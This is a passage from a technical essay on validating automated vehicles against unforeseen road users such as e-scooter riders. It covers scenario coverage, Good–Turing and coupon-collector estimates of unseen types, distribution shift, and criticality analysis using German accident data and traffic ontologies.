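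In the safety case, the developer can now truthfully claim that annotators agreed, the detector met its target, forecasts were accurate, and the tests covered the whole catalogue and the vehicle passed them all. But the conclusion that the vehicle is acceptably safe in this city also depends on the three classes of road user including everyone who matters on its streets. That assumption was reasonable in early 2017, and none of the later checks tested it.

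Fixing this also has to start with the catalogue of classes, because training the detector on scooter images achieves little if it can still output only "pedestrian" or "cyclist". Newer datasets have added classes. Besides Rasch and Pai's dataset, *Mixed Signals* (2025) has a class for portable personal mobility vehicles, which includes electric scooters, hoverboards and Segways.

### The defence from abstract scenarios

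A safety engineer could answer that the hypothetical developer was simply careless. A good catalogue would contain a scenario such as "a vulnerable road user crosses from the right", where "vulnerable road user" means anyone without a vehicle body around them. That definition covers pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and any future road users who also lack one, so the catalogue would not need to list types of machine.

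Nolte and colleagues recommend analysing hazards in abstract scenarios before choosing parameter ranges, and illustrate this with a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars. The hazardous behaviour is that the car keeps following its lane too fast to brake in time, and the safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. The car must therefore be able to respond to such people when they are hidden from view. The same analysis applies unchanged to a scooter rider.

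Mathew and colleagues' simulation also gives the defence some support. They replayed their encounter with the car at 20 km/h, changing the timing to create a conflict. A car that held its speed hit the rider in all three variants, even when the rider tried to get out of the way. With a simple braking rule, the car avoided both a cooperative and an uncooperative rider. The rule uses the rider's position and distance and the car's speed, so it does not depend on how the car classifies the rider. The simulation shows that braking can work without a correct label, but it covers only one encounter at low speed and cannot establish how often braking would work.

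The difficulty arises when engineers turn this functional scenario into a logical one and add a model of how the other party behaves. The middle column of the table below lists plausible choices for a catalogue written with pedestrians and cyclists in mind.

| What a test must specify | Choice for pedestrians and cyclists | E-scooter rider | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | From the right | From the right | Yes |
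| Speed when leaving the sidewalk | 0.5 to 2 m/s | 4 to 7 m/s | No |
| Appearance and speed | Upright and slow, or seated and fast | Upright and fast | No |
| Place on the road | Sidewalk for one, cycle lane or road for the other | All of these | In part |
| Ability to stop | Within a step, or as a bicycle brakes | As a scooter brakes | Uncertain |

Some of these gaps matter less when a test covers only the planning software and gives it the correct position and speed of every object. In that case, a cyclist crossing at 5 metres per second is a fair substitute for a scooter. The substitution fails once the test includes perception, because the car then has to recognise a scooter rider, who moves fast but looks like a slower road user. A catalogue that assigns each class of road user to one part of the street also fails to represent riders who use shared paths, cycle lanes and roads. *Watch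 Out E-scooter Coming Through* (Kegalle, Hettiachchi and colleagues, 2025) compared these three settings.

Behaviour models are harder to fix than ranges. Mathew and colleagues represent the rider as a point pushed by two forces. One, k × (v_des − v), pushes the rider towards the desired velocity. The other, A × e^(−bd), pushes the rider away from the car, where d is the distance to a reference point on the car. They set k to 100 newton-seconds per metre, A to 100 newtons and b to 3.5 per metre. At 1 metre from the reference point, the car pushes the rider away with only 3 newtons, while riding 0.1 metres per second below the desired speed produces a force of 10 newtons, so their "normal" rider practically ignores the car until the two are less than a metre apart.

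Real riders may behave quite differently. The study's roughly ten hours of driving contained no collision or near-collision, so the recordings cannot show what riders do in an emergency. A developer who relies on the abstract scenario has to choose such numbers for every new type of road user, usually before anyone has measured them.

High abstraction also makes coverage easy to achieve and therefore less informative. De Gelder and colleagues point out that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would cover every moment of any recording. In their own experiment, ten more specific categories covered about 75 per cent of the time in recordings of German motorway traffic. Adding a category for "no leading vehicle" would raise this to 100 per cent without any new observation. Similarly, a report would show "a vulnerable road user crosses from the right" as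 covered after ten thousand runs with pedestrians alone.

A defender of the fixed set can widen its ranges so that anyone can cross at up to 7 metres per second. That would have covered the rider behind the van, but it does not help with properties that nobody made into a parameter. For example, no range of speeds can represent a scooter rider leaving the scooter in the lane, or stepping off to push it. When the rider steps off to push, Rasch and Pai's scheme counts two objects, a pedestrian and a scooter, instead of one.

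The abstract scenario is therefore a sound basis for safety goals, which can outlast many changes in traffic. As test evidence, it covers only the ranges and behaviour models that engineers used. When a new road user appears, engineers have to compare it with those ranges and models, because fitting the sentence that describes the scenario is not enough.

### Is machine learning to blame?

Nolte and colleagues, from the Technical University of Braunschweig and several companies including Mercedes-Benz and MAN, argue that machine learning is only part of the problem, even though the rider's trouble seems to start with a trained detector. They cite the safety researcher Philip Koopman's remark that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee", the V-shaped development process that matches each design step with a test. But they see the open context as another major cause, which affects any automated vehicle,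 however it is built.

The hidden pedestrian is at risk because nobody specified areas where parked vehicles block the view and people may be standing. A car programmed entirely by hand would have the same defect. With machine learning, the training data must also contain labelled examples of such areas, but engineers can only write that requirement after they have noticed the omission. A hand-written program with two classes for people would also put the scooter rider in one of them.

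Some problems are specific to machine learning. Engineers cannot easily trace why a large network produced a given output, and a slight change in the input can change the output a great deal. This makes the network's response to an unfamiliar rider harder to predict than a written rule's. Nolte and colleagues also list the choice of labels and the distribution of classes in the training data as AI-specific issues, so machine learning and changing traffic can both cause problems in the dataset.

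The paper is a position paper with a hypothetical case study. It does not measure how many failures come from each source, and its claim that the open context is the root cause is based on reasoning rather than accident data. The reasoning holds for the scooter example, because a more accurate detector trained on the same classes would label the rider a pedestrian with greater confidence.

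## Can the amount still unseen be estimated?

Developers cannot list the road users that their recordings missed, but they can sometimes estimate how often such road users will turn up. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how likely the next animal they catch is to belong to a new species. Their standard method starts from the number of species caught exactly once.

### Counting what turned up once

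Suppose a test fleet logs 100,000 encounters with other road users and sorts them into types. Many types turn up thousands of times and a few only once. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, is the number of types seen exactly once (f₁) divided by the number of observations (n). It estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the types not yet seen, and therefore the chance that the next encounter is with a new type.

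If 20 types appeared once in the 100,000 encounters, the estimate is 20/100,000, or 0.0002. A fleet with 50,000 encounters a day would meet unseen types about 10 times a day. The estimate gives only the total, so those 10 encounters could involve 10 different types or one type 10 times.

The chance that a type with probability p is absent from n − 1 encounters and then turns up in the next one is p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The chance that it appears exactly once in n encounters is n times as large, because the single appearance can come at any of n places. Adding over all types and dividing by n shows that f₁/n equals, on average, the missing mass after n − 1 observations. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) explain this in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*. They also describe the estimate as a check in which the analyst removes each observation in turn and sees whether its type occurs elsewhere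 in the sample.

A count of 20 would typically vary by four or five from one recording campaign to the next, so the estimate of 0.0002 is uncertain by roughly a quarter either way.

The identity also holds only if encounters are independent, and in traffic they often are not. If one horse-drawn carriage passes the same test car four times in an afternoon, it counts as a type seen four times. The estimate is then lower than if the carriage had passed once, although the fleet has still found only one carriage. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) lists events that affect many vehicles of a fleet at once, such as floods, blizzards and Halloween costumes. Counting the days on which a type appeared, instead of the encounters, reduces this distortion.

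### Seen, but too seldom

One recorded carriage is hardly enough to train or test a vehicle. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) therefore adds a threshold τ, the number of examples a developer considers necessary. The blind-spot mass B(τ) is the total probability of all types with fewer than τ examples. When τ = 1, it equals the missing mass.

A system's overall accuracy is (1 − B) times its accuracy on well-supported types plus B times its accuracy on the rest. If B is 0.1 and the two accuracies are 99 and 70 per cent, the overall accuracy is 96.1 per cent, which is high even though the system does badly on a tenth of what it meets.

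Pal and colleagues tested the idea on data from wrist-worn motion sensors and on 275 hospital admissions, not on traffic. In both, types with fewer than five examples accounted for about 95 per cent of the probability. This high share is not very surprising, because they divided the sensor data very finely and the 275 admissions were spread over so many diagnosis codes that few codes had at least five cases.

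The published calculation also gives no weight to unseen types. It uses each type's share of the sample as its probability, so a type that never appeared counts as zero, and B(1) is always zero. A full Good–Turing version would be (1 × f₁ + 2 × f₂ + … + τ × f_τ)/n, where f_r is the number of types seen exactly r times. The published calculation in effect leaves out the last term, τ × f_τ. Suppose the fleet's log contains 20, 12, 9, 7 and 6 types seen one, two, three, four and five times, respectively. For τ = 5, the shorter sum gives 0.00099 and the full one 0.00129, so the omitted term is nearly a quarter of the total. For τ = 1, the omitted term is the entire total.

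### How many recordings would be enough?

A developer may also want to know how long to keep recording. The coupon collector's problem is to work out how many packets a collector must buy to own every picture card, if each packet contains one card at random. Hauer and colleagues applied it to traffic scenarios in 2019, using artificial data. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) applied it to real recordings.

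The researchers cut drone footage of German motorways into three-second scenarios, each with one vehicle and up to eight neighbours. A neural network sorted 9,841 of these into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The researchers then added one imaginary category with an assumed probability and had a computer draw categories at random until all of them, including the imaginary one, had come up. They repeated this 100,000 times. The table gives the number of draws that was enough in 95 per cent of the runs.

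| Known categories | New type has probability 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

The chance of missing a type with probability p in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ, as for the horse-drawn carriage. It falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/p, which explains the right-hand column. For p = 0.00001, that is about 299,600 draws. Two figures in the column are slightly lower than an exact calculation could produce. The researchers describe their results as approximations, because their precision target would have required trillions of runs.

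The jump in the left-hand column, from 3,853 to 29,986, probably has a different cause. When the network sorts the scenarios into more categories, some known categories may contain only one of the 9,841 scenarios. Such a category has a probability of about 0.0001, so finding it again takes about 30,000 draws, however common the imaginary category is. By this criterion, the same 9,841 scenarios are enough for 64 categories but far too few for 128. Hauer and colleagues had found that the number of categories made almost no difference, with 2,991 draws needed for 15 categories and 3,001 for 45.

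The researchers balanced their data so that staying in lane, moving left and moving right each made up about a third of the scenarios. Most real driving is within a lane, so the probabilities in the table differ from those on a real motorway.

They also conclude, too strongly, that a large enough dataset contains, with 95 per cent confidence, all categories more common than the assumed probability. This holds for a single unknown category. If there are 100 unknown categories, each with a probability of 0.00001, about five will be missing from 300,000 recordings, and finding all 100 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 760,000 recordings.

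A developer can use the coupon-collector method to calculate how long to search for something of a given rarity, but has to assume the rarity. The method cannot show whether anything is left to find. Good–Turing estimation is more useful for that because it starts from what the recordings contain.

### Coverage and completeness

In the motorway study, "completeness" means that every category has appeared. De Gelder and colleagues define it differently and distinguish it from coverage. This distinction leads to four questions.

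| | Compared with the operational design domain | Compared with the driving data |
|---|---|---|
| **Coverage** | Do the collected scenarios cover all its relevant aspects? | Do the collected scenarios cover all relevant aspects in the data? |
| **Completeness** | Do the driving data contain all its relevant details? | Do the collected scenarios describe all relevant details in the data? |

*Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, a 2025 review by de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, describes coverage as breadth and completeness as depth. A recording of an e-scooter rider that omits the rider's speed adds breadth but lacks depth. Researchers have written less about completeness than about any of the other five kinds of scenario metric in the review, and they do not agree on how to define it.

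Coverage is easier to calculate. In their motorway experiment, de Gelder and colleagues combined ten scenario categories with 18 tags, such as "truck" or "slower vehicle". All 180 combinations occurred at least ten times, so coverage was 100 per cent when they required ten examples of each. A coverage score puts no limit on the missing mass, because the missing mass lies outside the researchers' list.

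The review repeats an earlier proposal that a coverage metric should be a percentage and that 100 per cent should be achievable in practice. Such a metric makes it easier to decide when to stop testing, but it generally requires a list of everything to cover before testing begins. One metric in the review, by Glasmacher and colleagues, instead estimates the size of the whole space from how coverage grows as scenarios accumulate. Because it never reaches 100 per cent with a finite amount of data, it is a poor stopping rule, but it avoids implying that nothing remains unseen. It still accounts only for new values of known parameters.

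An older study shows how low coverage can be when the list is long. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) arranged features such as road type, weather and crossing pedestrians in a tree and counted the combinations that the tree allows. Their data came entirely from 100 five-minute runs in a driving simulator. They analysed each run from the viewpoint of every vehicle in it, which gave 113,767 segments.

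These segments contained 26 per cent of the classes in the full tree, leaving 3,702 unseen. The same segments covered a much larger share of smaller trees, reaching 100 per cent for a tree of roads, lanes and signs after 12,233 segments, and 48 per cent for a tree that also included other road users.

The figure for the full tree can be low even if new situations were rare. If the 3,702 unseen classes are 74 per cent of the total, the tree has about 5,000 classes, of which about 1,300 appeared in the simulation. Even if each of those had appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next segment would belong to an unseen class would be at most 1,300/113,767, or just over 1 per cent.

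This bound applies to additional segments of the same kind. Up to 200 vehicles shared each simulation's map and weather, so a run in different conditions could have shown more new classes. Some of the unseen classes may also be impossible, because Schallau and colleagues did not check whether every combination of features can occur. The simulator produced only the vehicles and pedestrians that its program contained, so more simulated driving could not have revealed a new kind of road user.

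### What counts as a type

All these results depend on how finely analysts divide the traffic into types. If they sort the test fleet's 100,000 encounters into motor vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, each class has thousands of examples. No class has exactly one, so the Good–Turing estimate is zero. If they instead sort the same recordings by every combination of clothing, posture and speed, nearly every encounter is unique and the estimate is close to 1.

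Pal and colleagues observed this effect in a public dataset of body movements. They divided the same recordings into 14 activities, then into 44 combinations of activity and sensor tilt, and then into 78 combinations that also included intensity. The blind-spot mass grew with each finer division. They point out that merging types can only lower this mass, so a coarse list gives a lower bound.

Two road users, such as an e-scooter and a bicycle, need separate types only if the difference between them matters for safety. In *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024), a report on their scenario database, de Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues likewise suggest a separate category where they expect the vehicle to behave differently. They describe the choice as a delicate balance between broad and specific categories.

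Developers learn which differences between road users matter partly from the road users they have already met. If a team counts the first e-scooter riders in its data as pedestrians, the estimate of the missing mass will not change. A team can reduce this risk by calculating the estimate with several ways of dividing road users into types, from coarse to fine, and examining the types that appear once in the finer divisions.

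### Fixing surprises one by one

An estimate of what is unseen also helps to judge the common practice of developing vehicles by driving until something goes wrong, fixing it and driving on. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, uses two invented cases to show how this can fail. In both, a vehicle meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles, and its makers test it for a billion miles.

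| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| **Number of kinds** | 100 | 100,000 |
| **Miles between surprises of one kind** | 100 million | 100 billion |
| **What a billion test miles show** | Every kind, about ten times each | About 1 per cent of the kinds |
| **Miles between surprises after fixing all of these** | Very many, if every fix works | 1.01 million |

The makers see about a thousand surprises whether there are few kinds or many. They can fix nearly all the kinds if there are few, but if there are many, almost every surprise is of a different kind, and a thousand successful repairs make the vehicle only 1 per cent safer. Making surprises ten times rarer would then take about 230 billion test miles. Koopman calls this limit the heavy tail testing ceiling. A heavy tail is a distribution in which very many rare kinds together account for much of the total.

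Good–Turing can help makers tell which case they are in. If there were 100 kinds of surprise, hardly any would have appeared exactly once after a billion miles. If there were 100,000, about 990 of the thousand surprises would be the only one of their kind, so the next surprise would have about a 99 per cent chance of being new. A company that logs its surprises carefully could make this check long before reaching a billion miles, if its engineers can agree on which surprises are of the same kind.

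Only data can settle whether real traffic resembles the second case, and Koopman's slide on the real-world distribution has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The argument also depends on each repair removing only one kind of surprise. A general rule, such as slowing down for anything in the road the vehicle does not recognise, could remove thousands at once. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) similarly calls for vehicles that can detect novelty and are robust to it.

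Koopman, Kane and Black warn that a fix may introduce a new fault, so test miles from before the fix no longer count in full. In a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman argues that makers need to catch only enough rare cases for the remaining risk to be acceptable. He thinks that point is "easily a decade away", if it is possible to reach at all.

### Why no estimator always works

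Good–Turing is most reliable when the tail is heavy, because many types then appear exactly once. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that no method, including Good–Turing, can reliably keep the relative error (the error divided by the true value) small for every possible distribution. If the true missing mass is 0.0002 and the estimate is 0.00002, the absolute error looks negligible, but the fleet with 50,000 encounters a day would meet an average of ten road users of unseen types each day instead of the predicted one.

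The proof begins with types whose probabilities halve each time: 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. It then splits each of the rarer types into a pair, with a quarter of the probability going to one and three-quarters to the other. Suppose a sample contains only one member of the rarest pair it reaches. If that is the less likely member, the missing mass is 7/5 of what it would be if the sample contained the more likely one instead. The sample looks the same in both cases, so any method must give the same estimate, which cannot be close to both true values.

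The probability of a sample like this never falls below a small fixed value, however large the sample grows. So for every method there is a distribution on which it repeatedly goes wrong. The proof guarantees a failure probability of only about 1 in 10,000, and Mossel and Ohannessian did not try to find the largest possible value. The theorem rules out a universal guarantee, but it does not show that estimates are usually bad.

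The Good–Turing estimate is unreliable when very few types have been seen exactly once. If each type is half as probable as the one before, for example, the average number of types seen once is about 1.4, whatever the sample size n. The estimate then jumps between 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on, and is often zero even though some types remain unseen. A developer with 200 types seen once has a usable estimate, but a developer with none can conclude only that the missing mass is probably small, not how small.

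The developer can make further assumptions, for example that the probabilities follow a power law, in which case Good–Turing does work. The journal version of the paper (Ohannessian and Mossel, 2019) extends the impossibility result to the tails of continuous quantities. It would apply, for example, to the chance that the next scooter rider is faster than every rider recorded so far.

### When the traffic changes

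Even the favourable results assume that future encounters come from the same traffic as the recorded ones. Suppose the 100,000 recorded encounters include no e-scooter. At 95 per cent confidence, the largest possible share of scooters, p, solves (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives about 0.00003, or 0.003 per cent. If the traffic stays the same, the fleet with 50,000 encounters a day would meet at most about 1.5 scooters a day on average.

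Two years later, scooter hire companies have arrived and scooters make up 1 per cent of encounters, more than 300 times the upper bound. The fleet now meets 500 a day. The calculation was correct, but its bound applied only to the traffic in the recordings, so it did not predict the increase.

The other methods have the same problem. The Good–Turing estimate from the old recordings is still 0.0002, although new types now make up at least 1 per cent of encounters. A coupon collector who draws cards from last year's series will never find one from this year's. In Koopman's example, the number of kinds of surprise is fixed, but in an open context it can grow while the makers fix the old ones.

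The total probability of the unseen types in the new traffic is at most the old missing mass plus δ, where δ is the largest change in the probability of any group of types between the old traffic and the new. This holds because the unseen types are themselves such a group, so their probability can have risen by at most δ. In the scooter example, the bound is 0.0002 + 0.01, or about 1 per cent. More recordings of the old traffic improve the first number but provide no information about the second, which here is fifty times larger.

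### Possible repairs

The most obvious fix is to use only recent data. If the share of scooters doubles every ten months, as hire trips once did, a ten-month average underestimates the current share by 28 per cent, and a one-month average by about 3 per cent. But a shorter window contains less data. If a fleet logs 10,000 encounters a month, one month of data can rule out only unseen types with a share above 0.03 per cent, which is ten times the limit from the 100,000 encounters logged in ten months.

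Recordings from other places can only partly make up for this. De Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues caution that simply pooling sources with different distributions produces inaccurate estimates. Recordings from a city that already has scooters can show how riders move, but not how many riders to expect in a city without scooters.

Developers can also watch for changes in the traffic. Pal and colleagues suggest estimating the blind-spot mass before release and monitoring for shifts afterwards. If scooters make up 1 per cent of encounters, there is a 95 per cent chance that the first will appear within 300 encounters, but the software must register it as something new. If it counts riders as pedestrians, a monitor has to look for a change among pedestrians. Suppose that 20 in every 10,000 pedestrians normally move faster than 4 metres per second. With scooter riders among them, the number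 rises to about 120, which a simple statistical test would detect. However, developers must have already chosen to monitor speed, and the alarm comes only after the vehicles have begun to meet the riders.

To predict anything about a change before it happens, developers have to assume how often new types of road user arrive. They could treat arrivals as random events with an average rate λ per year, so that the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − e^(−λT). If they count three new types in the past ten years, λ is 0.3, and the chance of another within a five-year service life is 78 per cent. But three events are so little evidence that the 95 per cent interval for λ runs from about 0.06 to 0.88, which gives a chance of anywhere from 27 to 99 per cent. The count also depends on whether developers treat a delivery robot and a driverless van as one type or two, and the rate does not measure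 how common or dangerous the next type will be.

Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, is designed to use as few assumptions as possible. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a full prior distribution, which assigns probabilities across all possible failure rates before the evidence comes in. In the conservative version, experts provide only one or two statements, and analysts then use the least favourable prior that fits those statements.

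Suppose engineers are 90 per cent confident that a vehicle fails in at most one in a million encounters, and they want to claim that it fails in fewer than one in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts 90 per cent of the probability at exactly one in a million and the other 10 per cent at one in 10,000, the lowest rate at which the claim is false. The chance of 10,000 encounters without a failure is about 0.99 at the lower rate and 0.37 at the higher one. After such a run, confidence in the claim is (0.9 × 0.99)/(0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.37), or about 96 per cent.

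If conditions may have changed, the engineers need a further claim, for instance that the vehicle fails no more often in the new traffic than in the old. Suppose they are 95 per cent confident of this and have 4 per cent doubt about their claim for the old traffic. In the worst case the two doubts add up to 9 per cent, which leaves a guaranteed confidence of 91 per cent. More driving in the old traffic can reduce the 4 per cent almost to zero, but it cannot raise the guaranteed confidence above 95 per cent. The engineers have to base that 95 per cent on what they know about road users who might arrive, because the old recordings contain no evidence about them.

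## How can engineers anticipate road users that are on no list?

Engineers can study what makes road users dangerous to one another, even though they cannot list machines that nobody has built yet. A cyclist who comes out from behind a parked van is at risk because the approaching driver cannot see them, their paths cross, and there is little time to react. Someone riding a machine invented next year would be at risk for the same reasons.

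The most developed method of this kind is criticality analysis. *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2021) proposed it as a way to map the infinite open context onto a finite set of results. The German project VVM, a successor to PEGASUS, then developed it for Level 4 and 5 cars in German cities. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) describes the revised method.

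### Finding factors and their causes

The criticality of a traffic situation is the combined risk to everyone involved if the situation continues. It rises as fewer actions remain that would avoid harm. A criticality phenomenon is a factor, or a combination of factors, associated with higher criticality, such as an obstructed view or a slippery road. The analysis takes one factor at a time:

1. Engineers find a candidate by asking experts or searching accident records and traffic recordings. They define it precisely enough for software to find it in data.
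2. They measure whether it goes with higher criticality, using a metric such as the time left before a collision. If it doesn't, they broaden it, narrow it or drop it.
3. They check whether an existing causal model already explains it. If none does, they draw a new model of what produces the factor and how it raises the risk.
4. They compare the model with data and correct it until it explains enough.
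5. They describe the situations in which the factor occurs as abstract scenarios, which state the relations between road users formally but leave out most of the numbers. Test engineers can later derive test cases from these.

The analysis stops when the data contain no strong association that the models leave unexplained.

The causal steps are necessary because associations can be misleading. In the German accident data, hard braking is the factor associated with the most injury accidents per kilometre. But drivers usually brake hard in response to danger, so forbidding it would be a poor safety measure.

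The same mistake could happen with scooters. Suppose cars brake hard in 10 of every 1,000 encounters on busy streets and in 2 of every 1,000 on quiet streets, whether or not they involve a scooter. If 80 per cent of scooter encounters take place on busy streets, compared with 20 per cent of other encounters, cars will brake hard in 8.4 of every 1,000 scooter encounters and in 3.6 of every 1,000 others. Scooters will look more than twice as dangerous. The type of street accounts for the whole difference, so replacing every scooter with a bicycle would not change how often cars brake hard.

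In *Grasping Causality for the Explanation of Criticality for Automated Driving*, Koopmann, Neurohr and colleagues (2022) handle such cases with the causal theory of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Engineers draw a graph in which each arrow stands for a possible direct influence. They then calculate P(braking | do(scooter)), the probability of hard braking if someone placed a scooter in the situation and changed nothing else. In the example, they average over the streets in their overall proportions and find the same probability of hard braking with and without a scooter.

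Koopmann and colleagues give the example of a slippery road, with a coefficient of friction of 0.4 or less. They use a graph to trace the friction back to causes such as rain and temperature, and from these they derive a rule for the vehicle, for instance not to operate in heavy rain at or below freezing. VVM did not get as far as deriving and evaluating such rules in practice. Neurohr and colleagues also report that the project modelled causes for only a few factors.

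### Can something that does not exist leave traces?

Criticality analysis assumes that the number of relevant phenomena is limited and manageable, and that these phenomena leave traces in a growing body of information. Neurohr (2021), in *Criticality Analysis as part of the VVMethods Safety Argumentation*, ties the first assumption to the finiteness of the results and the second to their completeness.

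The first assumption looks reasonable for single factors, but not for combinations of them. VVM's database held 299 factors in March 2022, many of them broader or narrower versions of one another. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), a review, describes building rare cases by combining factors, such as crossing paths, an obstructed view and a road user who ignores the right of way. From 299 factors, engineers could form about 4.4 million combinations of three. Many would be impossible or redundant, but nobody could examine the rest one by one.

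The second assumption is the difficult one for a road user that does not exist yet, because the machine has left no traces. However, the factors that would make it dangerous may already have left some. The table applies this idea to the four kinds of novelty.

| Newcomer | Already visible in older data | Not visible before it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot (new type of object) | Crossing paths, small things hidden by parked cars | A low box with nobody aboard, and what it does when blocked |
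| E-scooter rider (known object moving in a new way) | Crossing paths, high relative speed, ignored right of way | An upright person at cycling speed |
| Person putting a cone on a robotaxi (new behaviour) | A pedestrian on the road | The intention to immobilise the car |
| Hire scooters in another city (known type in a new place) | Nearly everything, in the first city's data | Local numbers and habits |

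The assumption can therefore hold for a new machine that combines known dangers in new ways, but it fails when the danger is new, at least until the first cases occur.

Traces can also come from sources other than traffic. The body of information in criticality analysis includes guidelines, expert surveys, published research and the laws of nature. Draft regulations can count too, such as the one that came before e-scooters were legalized in Germany.

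Sensors add a further class of danger. Neurohr and colleagues separate the limits of an idealised technology from the errors of a real product. Engineers can deduce the limits before anything is built. For example, a camera with a known field of view cannot detect what lies outside it. They can find product errors only by generalising from errors they have observed. These errors include misclassifications caused by an incomplete dataset, such as identifying a scooter rider as a pedestrian.

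Neurohr and colleagues define a perfect perception algorithm as one that interprets sensor information without error "into a pre-defined ontology", which is a fixed set of concepts. That set may not include scooters, in which case even a perfect algorithm could not identify them as scooters.

Neurohr and colleagues claim that a list of phenomena can reach saturation, meaning that new factors turn up less and less often as knowledge and data accumulate. They do not claim that it can be complete, and they add that new vehicles or regulations may bring unknown phenomena, so engineers have to keep updating the information to maintain the claim of saturation. Like a low missing mass, saturation describes the traffic that the analysts have studied.

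### The test on German accidents

VVM tested its list on the German In-Depth Accident Study (GIDAS), in which investigators document and reconstruct accidents in detail. The study began in July 1999 and is the largest of its kind in Germany, according to the *Accident research* page of the federal highway research institute (BASt). Babisch, Neurohr and colleagues (2023) present the analysis in *Leveraging the GIDAS Database for the Criticality Analysis of Automated Driving Systems*.

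The researchers started with 166 candidate factors and could translate 116 of them into database searches. Schoenawa and Neurohr's *Identification and Analysis of Criticality Phenomena within the GIDAS database* gives the sample as 12,997 urban accidents involving a passenger car. The 2023 VVM report gives 15,417 in its text, but its distribution and percentages match the lower number. The table groups that distribution, which excludes double counting between broad and narrow versions of a factor.

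| Factors present | Accidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | 0.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 2,197 | 16.9% |
| 4 to 7 | 7,139 | 54.9% |
| 8 to 11 | 3,279 | 25.2% |
| 12 to 17 | 288 | 2.2% |

Most accidents involve several factors at once. Paths crossed in 55.1 per cent of the cases, and something blocked the view in 22.9 per cent. An earlier search of 12,394 accidents had found a blocked view in 21.8 per cent, so the share changed little as the sample grew. Combinations of factors are also associated with more serious injuries. Of the accidents with crossing paths, 15.4 per cent caused at least one serious injury, compared with 21.4 per cent of those where the view was also blocked and the other party ignored the right of way.

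Neurohr (2021), in *Workshop Discussion*, offers two explanations for the 94 accidents in which the researchers found no listed factor: either the accidents are not relevant to automated vehicles, or the list is incomplete. A third possibility is that some of the 94 involve one of the 50 listed factors that the researchers could not search for because the database has no field for them.

The small number of unexplained cases is weaker support for the list than it seems. The factors include "intersection" and a vulnerable road user with access to the road. If a car hits a scooter rider who emerges from behind a van at a junction, the search will find at least four factors, and the accident will look explained. A new kind of road user could therefore appear in hundreds of accidents without adding to the 94 unexplained cases. The stricter test of whether a causal model accounts for the danger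 might reveal the new road user, but VVM carried it out for only a few examples.

GIDAS also has gaps that matter more for an automated car than for a human driver. Neurohr and colleagues note that it covers only accidents with injuries and depends partly on the memory of those involved. It contains no near misses and no situations that people handle easily but an ADS might not, so a person who puts a cone on a robotaxi would not appear in it.

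Recordings of ordinary traffic can fill some of these gaps if a metric can pick out the dangerous moments. In one VVM example, the best threshold for time to collision correctly classified 71 per cent of the critical cases and 94 per cent of the uncritical ones. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) dismisses two other metrics as unreliable because they rated nearly 100 per cent of cases as critical. Such metrics would not distinguish encounters with a new type of road user from the rest of the traffic.

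### Giving a newcomer a place among known concepts

An ontology is a formal list of concepts and the relations between them, written so that software can draw conclusions from it. Westhofen and colleagues built one for urban traffic on the six-layer model. Three of its definitions, slightly simplified, determine what happens to a scooter rider:

- Bicyclist ≡ Human ⊓ ∃rides.Bicycle
- Pedestrian ≡ Human ⊓ ¬∃drives.Vehicle
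- VRU ≡ Bicyclist ⊔ Pedestrian

A cyclist is defined as a human who rides a bicycle, a pedestrian as a human who drives no vehicle, and a vulnerable road user (VRU) as a pedestrian or a cyclist. If engineers record an e-scooter as a vehicle and its rider as the driver, the rider is neither a pedestrian nor a cyclist, and so not a VRU.

The obvious repair is to add that every scooter rider is a VRU. But the definition of VRU still has only two members, so the software would conclude that every scooter rider is a cyclist or a pedestrian. If the ontology also says that they are neither, it now contradicts itself as soon as a scooter rider appears. Engineers have to loosen the definition first, so that cyclists and pedestrians are examples of vulnerable road users and no longer the complete set. They can then add a general axiom, using ⊑ for "is a kind of":

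Human ⊓ ∃rides.Open_Vehicle ⊑ VRU

In Westhofen and colleagues' ontology, an open vehicle is one without a body around the rider, and riding means being in stable physical contact with the thing ridden, whether sitting or standing. When e-scooters arrive, engineers add the single fact E_Scooter ⊑ Open_Vehicle, and the ontology's rules for vulnerable road users then apply to the rider. For example, a vulnerable road user within 4 metres of a traffic lane counts as a "vulnerable road user with road access". In the GIDAS analysis, that factor is associated with about 373 injury accidents per billion kilometres, the fourth-highest figure.

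This axiom gives engineers a reason to be cautious around the rider, but it doesn't supply the rider's speed, braking distance or appearance to the sensors. It doesn't apply to a delivery robot, because the robot carries no human. Somebody still has to enter the new fact. An ontology makes that quick and applies the consequences to every scenario that mentions vulnerable road users. This suits a known type in a new city and a known object that moves in a new way, but it doesn't warn engineers that a new machine is coming.

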